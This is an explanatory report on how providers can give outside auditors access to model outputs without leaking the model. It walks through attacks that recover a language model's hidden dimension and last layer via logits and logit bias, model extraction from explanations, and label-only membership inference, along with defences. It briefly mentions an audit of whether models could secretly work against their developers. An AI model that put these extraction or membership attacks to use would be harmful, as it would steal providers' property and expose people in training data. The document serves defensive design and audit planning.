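GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden dimension, $h$, is typically a few thousand. The model therefore computes 100,000 logits from a few thousand numbers, which limits the lists of logits it can produce.

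Suppose a toy model has two numbers in its hidden state and four tokens in its vocabulary, and it returns the logits 3, 3, 1, 1 for one prompt and 4, 2, 2, 0 for another. Any other list it can produce is a multiple of the first plus a multiple of the second. The list 7, 5, 3, 1 is possible because it is the sum of the two, but 7, 5, 3, 2 is not. An outsider who doesn't know the hidden dimension can find it by collecting replies until new ones are combinations of earlier ones, then counting the independent replies.

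Real replies contain rounding errors, so no reply is an exact combination of others. The standard remedy is singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into separate patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. Genuine patterns have large singular values, and those produced by rounding have tiny ones. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. Once they had slightly more than 2,048 full lists of logits, the singular values dropped sharply at the 2,047th, one away from the true hidden dimension.

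The same calculation recovers most of the information in the last layer. If $Q$ is the table of logits with one column per prompt, then

$$Q = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\text{and}\quad U\Sigma = WG$$

where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. The attacker obtains $WG$ instead of $W$. The outputs can't settle what $G$ is, because a model with the last layer $WG$ and the hidden state $G^{-1}g$ would return the same logits:

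$$(WG)(G^{-1}g) = Wg$$

The attacker also learns nothing definite about the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, and so can't run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. For now, the attack is useful because it reveals the hidden dimension, which tends to increase with a model's total size. Developers often keep that size secret.

Providers didn't publish full lists of logits, so both groups had to reconstruct them from top-k outputs. They used an option called logit bias, which lets customers add a number to any token's logit, for example to stop the model from using a word. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of −2 in the Eiffel Tower example, far too low to appear in the top five. The attacker adds 100, which raises "Paris" to 98 and puts it at the top of the list, while "Yes" stays at 6. The difference between their log-probabilities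 is now 92. Subtracting this from the bias of 100 shows that "Paris" was originally 8 below "Yes". With a top-five list, each query measures four new tokens against "Yes", so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

Carlini and colleagues, with OpenAI's permission, used a refined version of this method to find the hidden dimensions of five OpenAI models. OpenAI confirmed that all five were correct.

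| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They reconstructed nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the singular values dropped between index 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty replies would push the estimate up. From that guess, they suggested that the model used about 7 billion parameters at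 a time, like other models of that width.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to them. Hiding log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack if customers can still set a logit bias, because they can raise a token's bias until the model picks it, and the bias needed reveals the logit. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returned the top five log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that worked once a provider had removed logit bias. How much a public tier leaks therefore depends on the settings users can change as well as the outputs they receive.

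These experiments no longer reflect what public tiers expose. OpenAI had already retired ada and babbage when the results appeared, and its current flagship returns no log-probabilities. But an auditor tier with full logits would make the attack possible again, with far fewer queries. For a model like babbage, an auditor would need slightly more than 2,048 queries to find both the hidden dimension and the last layer. Through the public API, Carlini and colleagues needed up to 4 million queries for the dimension and up to 40 million for the layer. Full probabilities would work as well as logits, because the constant they leave out, which is shared by all the logits, hardly affects the calculation.

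Scoring, which returns the probability of a token the auditor names, leaks information about the model much more slowly. To find a hidden dimension of 2,048, an auditor would have to score about 2,050 tokens after each of about 2,050 prompts. At one token per query, that is 4.2 million queries, far more than most audits would need. An auditor can use scoring to find exactly how likely a reply is to begin with "Sure" while learning very little else.

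Saved logits can also weaken the public tier. Finlayson and colleagues point out that someone with as many independent full outputs as the hidden dimension can work out any further output from a small part of it. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that this reduces the calls needed for a full output from at least 20,000 to about 800. The outputs need to be collected only once and can then be shared. If an auditor's 4,096 saved outputs leaked, anyone using a public API with top-five lists and logit bias could use them to recover full outputs in fewer calls. Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless consider it useful on balance that outputs leak this information, since it also lets outsiders tell which model they are using.

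### Explanations

One explanation can give away the entire credit model, because the gradient of its logit consists of the weights themselves:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j} = w_j$$

The auditor can work out the constant from the score that comes with the gradient. Sending the gradient of the probability instead doesn't hide the weights, because each entry is $p(1-p)w_j$ and the auditor can calculate $p(1-p)$ from the score. For the applicant with a probability of 0.7006, $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 and the entry for missed payments is −0.063. Dividing −0.063 by 0.21 gives the weight of −0.30 again.

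Simpler explanations leak in the same way. If an application listed two missed payments and the lender says they lowered the logit by 0.60, the attacker knows each one lowers it by 0.30. A lender that names only the three largest influences and lumps the other 17 features together reveals at most three weights per reply. The attacker then has to find applications in which other features matter most.

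*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the attack to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type. Each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays constant. When one unit switches, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's weights. The attacker moves along a straight line through input space, finds each switch by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other.

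An attacker who sees gradients needs on the order of $h \log h$ queries to extract a network with $d$ features and $h$ hidden units. With scores alone, the attacker needs at least on the order of $dh$, because each reply contains one number instead of $d$. Gradients therefore help most when inputs have many features, as images do. The proof requires that no hidden unit's weights be a linear combination of the others', which rules out networks with more hidden units than features.

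Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers to match both the originals' scores and their gradients. The first three rows of the table show how many queries it takes to reconstruct each model.

| Task and model | With gradients | With scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | 1 | 784 |
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
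| Photographs, the same kind of network | 100 | 10,000 |
| Photographs, VGG11 and ResNet-18 | About a tenth as many queries to reach 75% accuracy | |

The advantage of having gradients shrank from a factor of 784 to about 10 as the models became more complex. It almost disappeared when the attacker guessed the design wrongly and tried to copy a VGG11 network with a ResNet-18. Smoothing the gradients, which some explanation tools do to make them easier to read, barely affected the attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, describes the comparison as one between gradients and labels, but the queries without gradients returned the model's full scores. Adding gradients to an auditor tier that already includes scores would therefore increase the risk. It is unclear by how much for a language model, since ResNet-18 is tiny by comparison.

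### Finding out who was in the training data

An attacker who copies a model can then use the copy to expose people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An earlier attack had needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr's team used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computer, where further queries were free and hidden from the provider.

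Membership inference can take a single query when the model returns confidence scores, because the attacker only has to check whether the model is unusually confident about a record. Returning only labels hides that confidence, but *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives ways to estimate it.

Their method relies on the distance between a record and the nearest input that gets a different label. For a logistic regression, this distance is the size of the logit divided by a constant:

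$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Ranking records by distance from the decision boundary therefore gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. In a neural network the relationship is only approximate, but records from the training data still tend to lie further from the boundary. The attacker can estimate the distance by searching for the boundary directly, or by adding random noise to a record many times and counting how often the label changes.

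The table shows how often each attack correctly identified whether a record was in the training data. Half the records were, so random guessing would score 50%. The simplest attack labels a record as training data if the model classifies it correctly, and as not training data otherwise.

| Data | Simplest attack | Scores | Labels with altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
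| Shopping records (Purchase) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Hospital records (Texas) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Income records (Adult) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Labels revealed nearly as much as scores, but each guess took many more queries. On photographs, the attacker needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the score-based attack, at a cost of around 25 cents. For the other three datasets, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used 10,000 queries per record. They also tested MemGuard, a defence that alters scores without changing labels. On the shopping records, it reduced the accuracy of the score-based attack to 50% but left the label-based attack at 87.4%.

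The high percentages come from models that had memorised much of their training data. On photographs, even the simplest attack reached 83.5%, which implies that the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. The income model, which is closest to the lender's, had a much smaller gap, and its scores and labels both revealed little. A lender may protect its borrowers more by preventing memorisation than by hiding scores.

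There is still an argument for withholding scores. In practice, far fewer than half of the people an attacker checks will be in the training data. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 are, and the attack is right 88% of the time for both members and non-members. It identifies 880 members but wrongly flags 11,880 non-members, so only about 7% of the people it flags are members. To do real harm, the attacker needs a method that wrongly flags very few people, even if it misses most members.

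Label-only attacks have been weak by this standard. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) found in *Chameleon* that existing ones were ineffective at low false-positive rates. Their own attack did much better, but it requires the attacker to insert altered records into the training data beforehand. *OSLO* (2024) likewise reports that earlier label-only attacks struggled to find many members without many false alarms, and proposes one that needs only a single label. A provider therefore gains more by hiding scores than the near-tie between labels and scores in average accuracy suggests.

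### Distilling a language model from its text

Each token in a language model's reply is also a label, chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so people can still distill the model from a public tier that withholds log-probabilities. Withholding them makes each reply less informative.

In distillation, the original model is the teacher and the copy is the student. At each position in a text, the teacher gives token $i$ a probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss:

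$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

A student model trained on the teacher's full probabilities learns from every token in the vocabulary at once. If it is trained on text instead, it sees only the token the teacher picked, so the training target is 1 for that token and 0 for all the others. When the teacher samples at temperature 1, the two losses are equal on average, so text carries the same information with a lot of noise added.

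In the Eiffel Tower example, full probabilities give the student the exact probability of "No", 0.169. To estimate this from text with a standard error of 0.01, the copier would need about 1,400 replies to the same question. At temperature 0, every reply would be "Yes", so the copier could not estimate the probability from replies at all. A top-two list would give the exact figure in one query, so even a short list can be valuable to someone distilling a model.

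However, a copier rarely needs such precision. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between attacks that aim for accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original on some task, and attacks that aim for fidelity, where it gives the same output for every input. Someone building a rival chatbot mainly wants accuracy. They need a student that answers "Yes", and it matters little whether the probability is 0.76 or 0.90. They can also ask thousands of different questions instead of repeating one, and a 500-token answer supplies 500 training examples. Text can also be easier to use, because probabilities refer to the teacher's vocabulary and a student that splits words differently can't use them directly.

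When Tramèr and colleagues copied small neural networks, training on labels took 20 times as many queries as training on scores and produced a slightly worse copy. Those networks had about a thousand parameters on average, so the factor of 20 can't be carried over to a language model. Copying a language model from its text should still take more queries than copying it from its probabilities, since the probabilities contain everything in the text and more.

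An attack that is possible but slow becomes more dangerous when it becomes 20 times cheaper. Finlayson and colleagues underrated this harm when they argued that cheaper access to full outputs would do providers little harm because distillation was already a known threat. Carlini and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether stealing a layer adds anything to the threat from ordinary distillation. For a provider whose main worry is a rival with similar abilities, limiting how much text each customer can collect may matter more than keeping logits secret.

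## Setting the contents and limits of each tier

A provider can design an auditor tier by finding, for each audit question, the least revealing output that answers it. The provider then chooses the output's form (for example, the probability of one token or of a whole list of tokens), its precision and the query budget.

An auditor may want to know how likely a language model is to begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure". If the probability is 0.001, estimating it by counting replies takes too many queries, and a list of the five most likely tokens would probably omit "Sure". The full list of probabilities would expose the model's last layer, so the provider should return only the probability of "Sure". It should round the log-probability, because rounding the probability itself to two decimals would turn 0.001 into 0.00. Rounding the log-probability to one decimal turns −6.908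 into −6.9 and never changes the probability by more than about 5%. The query budget should let the auditor average the probability over many dangerous requests. The standard deviation of a probability can't exceed 0.5, so 2,500 requests give a standard error of at most 0.01, and a much smaller one if nearly all the probabilities are close to zero.

Outputs that each reveal little can reveal a lot when combined, so the provider also has to test the complete tier against known attacks.

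### Three access levels for frontier models

Companies that release the most capable models often let outside evaluators test them for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining it with three access levels (AL). Each level also covers information about the model and the time allowed, but the table shows only access to the model.

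| Level | What evaluators can use | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Text, including the model's reasoning; versions from earlier in training or without refusal training; a switch for the safety filters | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | All of AL1, plus log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and the safety filters' responses | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
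| AL3, white-box | All of AL2, plus full logits, gradients, internal activations and more flexible fine-tuning | More innovative | A release decision that depends on the results |

The main argument for including log-probabilities in AL2 is that they let evaluators estimate a model's performance directly, so evaluators need fewer sampled replies. Charnock and colleagues note that this can partly make up for a short evaluation. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI had also set a precedent by offering log-probabilities through its API. AL3 contains methods that, according to the paper, no outside evaluator had yet tried on a closed model.

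The levels therefore describe practice and the Code's wording, which the paper describes as open to interpretation. They don't rank outputs by how much they leak. The grey-box level in particular covers kinds of access with very different risks. The probability of one token reveals only a single number about the model, while fine-tuning lets an evaluator remove the model's refusals, and full log-probabilities reveal its hidden dimension. The paper lists all three as grey-box, even though it warns about the risk from full log-probabilities.

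The line between AL2 and AL3 has a similar problem. Only AL3 includes full logits, but a complete list of log-probabilities leaks practically as much. Leakage depends more on how many tokens the provider reports values for, and who chooses those tokens, than on whether the values are logits or log-probabilities. Even AL1 includes a version of the model without refusal training, which a malicious evaluator could misuse far more easily than a list of probabilities.

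Charnock and colleagues intend their classification to let companies choose different levels of access in different respects. For example, a provider could offer an auditor a few log-probabilities without offering fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could provide AL2 access today because technical and legal safeguards can handle the remaining risks. For log-probabilities, these safeguards include controls on the output itself.

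### Rounding, noise and summaries

Rounding to two decimals barely affects calibration tests or averages over thousands of cases, but it prevents an auditor from measuring the effect of a small change in the input. In the credit model, an extra $1,000 of income raises the applicant's probability from 0.7006 to about 0.704, and both figures round to 0.70.

An attacker can still recover exact values by searching for the point where the rounded score changes. The lender's report switches from 0.70 to 0.71 when the true probability reaches 0.705, a logit of 0.871. The attacker raises the applicant's income until the score switches, about $1,400 higher, and then knows the exact logit for that application. Each exact value might take 20 queries to find, instead of the one it would take without rounding. Rounding slows an attacker who can choose inputs freely, but it doesn't protect a model with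 only 21 unknown numbers.

Noise interferes with a wider range of audit questions. Suppose the lender adds random noise with a variance of 0.04 to every score, a standard deviation of 0.2. If the applicants' true scores have the same variance, the total variance doubles, and the auditor needs 800 queries per group instead of 400 to estimate an average with a standard error of 0.01. Questions about individual applicants become much harder to answer. A true score of 0.70 could easily come back as 0.50 or 0.90, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the applicant was near the cut-off. Carlini and colleagues likewise conclude that adding enough noise to a language model's logits would stop their attack, but might make the outputs less useful.

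A provider can also return a summary and withhold the raw values. It might give the auditor a calibration table instead of 5,000 scores, or a text's perplexity instead of a log-probability for each token. The auditor then has to trust the provider's calculation and can't use the raw values to investigate unexpected results.

Summaries can also leak the values behind them. The three-token text with log-probabilities of −0.28, −1.20 and −0.60 has a perplexity of 2.00, and its first two tokens alone have a perplexity of 2.10. An auditor who asks for both can calculate

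$$2\log 2.10 - 3\log 2.00 \approx -0.60$$

which is the log-probability of the last token. By changing that token, the auditor can get the probability of any token in the vocabulary. A minimum length and some rounding make this harder. If the text has 100 tokens and a perplexity near 2, rounding the perplexity to one decimal blurs the sum of the log-probabilities by up to 2.5, which is enough to hide a value of −0.60. A very unlikely token would still show up.

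### Short lists and fixed tokens

How much an auditor loses with a short list depends on whether the list includes the relevant tokens. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested a case where it nearly always does. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved maths problems from two standard datasets, then each judged whether its own solutions were correct. The confidence score was the probability of "YES" divided by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO".

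An auditor who saw only the verdict would have little information about whether a solution was correct. The verdict's AUROC for separating correct solutions from wrong ones was between 0.52 and 0.70 across the six combinations of model and dataset. The score raised this to between 0.70 and 0.87. Gulati and Wunder then recalculated the scores from only the 20 most likely tokens, the most that a commercial API typically returns, and the AUROC changed by at most $9.2 \times 10^{-5}$. In four of the six combinations, at least one verdict token was always among those 20. In the worst combination, both were missing for only 7 of 4,883 solutions.

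For this audit, a top-20 list is as good as the full distribution. But the models were prompted to answer with one of two words, and they put almost all their probability on those two, so the result doesn't carry over to rare tokens such as "Sure". It also comes from fairly small models and only from maths.

The study also shows what an auditor might gain from access to the models' internal activations as well as their outputs. When an auditor reviewed the 5% of solutions with the lowest scores, a probe trained on those activations caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the confidence score did. But the probe needed thousands of solutions already marked right or wrong, and it performed worse on every model when the training examples came from the other dataset.

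A yes-or-no audit doesn't even need 20 tokens. The provider could fix a short list of answer tokens before the audit, including different spellings of "YES" and "NO", and return log-probabilities only for those. This gives strong protection against the attack on the last layer. If the provider reports the logits of $k$ fixed tokens for many prompts, they form a table with $k$ rows and one column per prompt:

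$$Q_k = W_k H, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q_k) \le k$$

$W_k$ contains the rows of the last layer for those tokens, and $H$ contains the hidden states. The rank is the number of independent columns, which the attacker counts to find the hidden dimension. A table with 20 rows can't have more than 20 independent columns, however many prompts the auditor sends, so the count stops at 20 even if the hidden dimension is 2,048. The same limit applies to log-probabilities, since they also fill only 20 rows.

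In the toy model with two numbers in its hidden state, the first token had logits of 3, 4 and 7 in three replies. Each of these numbers is a multiple of the others, so an attacker who sees only that token counts one independent reply and can't discover the second dimension. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker can succeed without seeing logits for the whole vocabulary, but needs them for more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions.

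Limiting the number of tokens scored per query doesn't protect the model's hidden dimension if the auditor can choose the tokens. They can request scores for tokens 1 to 20, then 21 to 40 for the same prompt, and combine the replies into one table. Finding a hidden dimension of 2,048 this way takes about 211,000 queries at 20 tokens per query, compared with 4.2 million at one token per query. Auditors with different fixed lists can also combine their results, so the provider should give everyone the same list and rarely change it.

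Logit bias creates another way around a fixed list. Carlini and colleagues found that one reported log-probability is enough for an attack even if the only bias a user can apply is −1. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.756. Lowering the logit of "No" by 1 makes "No" less likely and raises "Yes" to 0.8464. The size of the rise reveals the original probability of "No":

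$$\frac{1 - 0.756/0.8464}{1 - 1/e} = 0.169$$

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list of words that the model may not use. This alone doesn't solve the problem if the API calculates probabilities after removing the blocked words. Blocking "No" would raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.756 to 0.910, and an auditor could again calculate the probability of "No" as $1 - 0.756/0.910$, or 0.169. The provider should therefore calculate reported probabilities from the original logits, before applying the block-list. Leaving logit bias out of the auditor tier is safest, though auditors then can't use it to steer the model's replies.

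Fixed tokens also take away a useful check for model updates. Finlayson and colleagues show that outsiders can detect certain kinds of update from full outputs, but 20 tokens are too few for that method.

### What a query budget can protect

Some audits may need full lists of logits. The provider can still keep the hidden dimension secret by limiting how many lists it returns, because a table with one list per column doesn't reveal the hidden dimension if it has fewer columns than that dimension. The limit has to count positions in the text rather than queries, since one query can return a list for every token of the reply. If each reply is 500 tokens long, five replies supply 2,500 columns, more than enough for a hidden dimension of 2,048.

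Carlini and colleagues raise two objections to limiting logit-bias queries. A cap just below the model's hidden dimension would reveal that dimension. The provider would also have to record every user's queries and, to stop people from opening several accounts, track all users together, which creates privacy risks. Both tasks are easier in an auditor tier, where there are few users and the provider knows who they are.

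Any query budget large enough for an audit of approval rates would also let someone with exact scores copy the credit model's weights. The audit takes 5,000 queries, and copying the model takes 21.

### When users pool their outputs

A provider may set sensible limits for each user and still reveal too much when users share what they receive. For example, if the lender adds new noise with a variance of 0.04 to every reply, ten users who ask about the same applicant, or one user who asks ten times, can average the replies and reduce the variance to $0.04/10 = 0.004$. The standard deviation of the noise then falls from 0.2 to 0.063.

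The lender can prevent this within a tier by storing the noise and giving everyone the same noisy score for the same application. But it also has to decide how noise in the public tier relates to noise in the auditor tier. *Enabling Multi-level Trust in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem for organisations that give more accurate copies of a dataset to people they trust more.

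They show that two apparently natural methods fail. One is to draw separate noise for each copy. In their example, the data have variance 1, the noise in Alice's copy has variance 1, and the noise in Bob's has variance 4. Alone, Alice can estimate the data with a mean squared error of 0.5 and Bob with 0.8. By combining their copies, they can reduce the error to 0.44. As more people with independent copies join them, the error approaches zero.

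The other method, using the same noise at different sizes, is worse. Suppose the true score is 0.70 and the lender adds 0.02 for the auditor and ten times as much for the public. The auditor sees 0.72 and the public 0.90. Anyone who has both and knows the ratio can remove the noise completely:

$$\frac{10 \times 0.72 - 0.90}{10 - 1} = 0.70$$

Li and colleagues instead add the noise in stages. The lender makes the auditor's value by adding a little noise to the true score, then makes the public value by adding further, independent noise to the auditor's value. Because the public value is just a noisier version of the auditor's, an auditor who combines the two learns nothing more about the true score. In the example with Alice and Bob, the error of their joint estimate goes back to 0.5, the same as Alice's alone.

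All public users must receive the same value. Suppose the noise in the auditor's copy has a variance of 0.01, and each public user's copy adds an independent draw of noise with a variance of 0.03. Ten public users could then average their values and get a result with a variance of $0.01 + 0.003 = 0.013$, which is almost as accurate as the auditor's copy.

The proofs by Li and colleagues assume Gaussian noise and attackers who combine copies linearly. *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* (Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas, 2015) reaches a similar result without that limit on the attacker. Differential privacy uses a number called epsilon ($\varepsilon$) to measure how far an answer can shift the odds between two possible values of the hidden data. A smaller epsilon means more privacy.

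In the version they use, an answer can change the odds between two values by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the values. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, a variance of 0.04 corresponds to an epsilon of about 7.1 and a variance of 0.01 to about 14.1. The public value can therefore shift the odds between true scores of 0.60 and 0.70 by a factor of at most 2.0, and the auditor's value by at most 4.1. Together, the two values can shift the odds by a factor of at most 8.3 if their noise is independent, or 4.1 if it is nested.

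To produce the public value, the lender leaves the auditor's value unchanged with a probability of one quarter and otherwise adds fresh Laplace noise with a variance of 0.04. This step doesn't require the true score. Koufogiannis and colleagues also show how to give a more accurate value to someone who already has the public one. This is useful when a member of the public later becomes an approved auditor, because the earlier release doesn't reduce the accuracy of the later one. A provider can't move someone from the accurate value back to the public one, because it can't take back what it has already released.

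Both methods assume that every copy describes the same quantity, but an attacker who can choose inputs can ask for many slightly different ones. Raising the applicant's income by $1 changes the probability by about 0.000003, and the lender treats this as a new application with new noise. Averaging the scores from 400 such applications reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.2 to 0.01. The lender could give very similar applications the same noise, but the attacker can also learn from applications that are further apart, because the same 21 numbers determine every score. Nested noise can protect individual scores from pooling when the list of cases is fixed, but it can't by itself stop someone from copying the model, and these guarantees for scores don't cover the people in the training data.

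Nesting works without noise too. Suppose a provider rounds the probability of "Yes", 0.756, to the nearest 0.05 for auditors and the nearest 0.1 for the public. The auditor sees 0.75 and knows the true value is between 0.725 and 0.775. If the provider calculates the public figure from the exact probability, it reports 0.8, which shows that the true value is at least 0.75 and lets the auditor halve the range. If the provider instead rounds the auditor's 0.75, with halves going up, the public figure is still 0.8 but gives the auditor no new information.

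### Tiers for the credit model and the language model

The table applies these choices to both examples. The credit model's auditor can submit 5,000 past applications, 2,500 from each group, to compare approval rates. For robustness tests, the auditor can submit another 100 applications and 20 variants of each, one for every feature, which brings the total to 7,100 queries. Scores with two decimals are precise enough for most of this work. The lender doesn't add noise because it would make the audit less accurate without preventing someone from copying the model.

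Under these settings, the auditor can still work out the credit model. Withholding the scores wouldn't prevent this, because about 400 well-chosen labels are enough to reproduce the model's decisions. The lender therefore has to rely on its choice of auditor and the terms of access. The controls protect the language model better, because the auditor can get useful probabilities without learning the hidden dimension. In both cases, the auditor's reply includes everything in the public reply, so seeing both replies to the same query gives the auditor no extra information. Neither tier includes gradients, full logits or hidden layers, and an audit that needs them should take place in a secure environment.

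| Tier | Output | Inputs and query budget | What an audit can test | What the tier still reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model, public | Label | One decision per application | Approval rates, if enough applicants share their results | Little from one application, but all the model's decisions if someone can submit hundreds of invented ones |
| Credit model, auditor | Label and score with two decimals | 5,000 past applications, and 100 more with 20 variants each | Gaps in approvals and scores, calibration, and the effect of changing one feature | Enough to copy the model |
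| Language model, public | Text, without log-probabilities or logit bias | Any prompt, with a limit on the total amount of text | Whether replies are false or harmful, with many samples for rare behaviour | Text for distillation |
| Language model, auditor | Text; log-probabilities of 20 fixed tokens at the start of the reply, with one decimal; perplexity with one decimal; no logit bias | 2,500 prompts, and 500 texts of at least 100 tokens | The public tier's questions, plus the probability of openings such as "Sure", confidence in yes-or-no answers, and how well the model predicts a text | Text for distillation, and 20 numbers per prompt, from too few tokens to find the hidden dimension |

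## Who qualifies as an auditor and who decides

The lender's auditor tier contains enough information to copy the credit model, so the lender's main protection is the choice of auditor. Suppose three outsiders ask for access. One is the national banking supervisor. Another is a consultancy that has tested credit models for years and also builds them for rival lenders. The third is a university researcher who has published an article accusing the lender of discrimination. If the lender decides alone, it has an obvious motive to turn the researcher away, however good the research is.

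A regulator, a body that accredits auditors or an independent committee could decide instead. Each would apply different criteria, and each tends to fail in different ways.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Frontier AI companies mostly choose their own auditors. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced an arrangement with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

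Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR is on the highest.

| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined question | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can challenge publicly | None announced |
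| Third | Roughly what an employee can | Much the same as on the second level | METR |

These levels determine how broadly evaluators can investigate and how freely they can publish, rather than how much detail they get in model outputs. An evaluator on the first level might need exact log-probabilities to answer its one question, while one on the third might spend most of its time reading documents.

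A good working relationship with Anthropic appears to matter a lot. The company told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models operate. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. An evaluator can therefore gain independence over time, but the company it evaluates decides whether to grant it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

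The ban on architecture also limits the outputs Anthropic can offer. Anyone with a few thousand full lists of logits can work out a model's hidden dimension, which is part of its architecture. An agreement that grants full logits but withholds the architecture therefore needs to cap the number of lists or forbid the calculation. Log-probabilities for 20 fixed tokens avoid the problem. The two sides should settle this before the audit starts, because an evaluator could otherwise discover the hidden dimension by accident during an ordinary analysis.

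### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. The table combines the announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the magazine Mother Jones.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
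| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour), with a second assessment of monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests of trained models | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

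OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

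Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that the company often approves individual members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can speak to. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

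OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, but that doesn't explain why the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but still concluded that the programme did not meet the September pledge.

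Access to staff matters even in an audit of outputs. An auditor with log-probabilities needs to know whether the provider calculated them before or after removing blocked words, since the order changes the figures. The auditor can learn this only from an engineer or accurate documentation.

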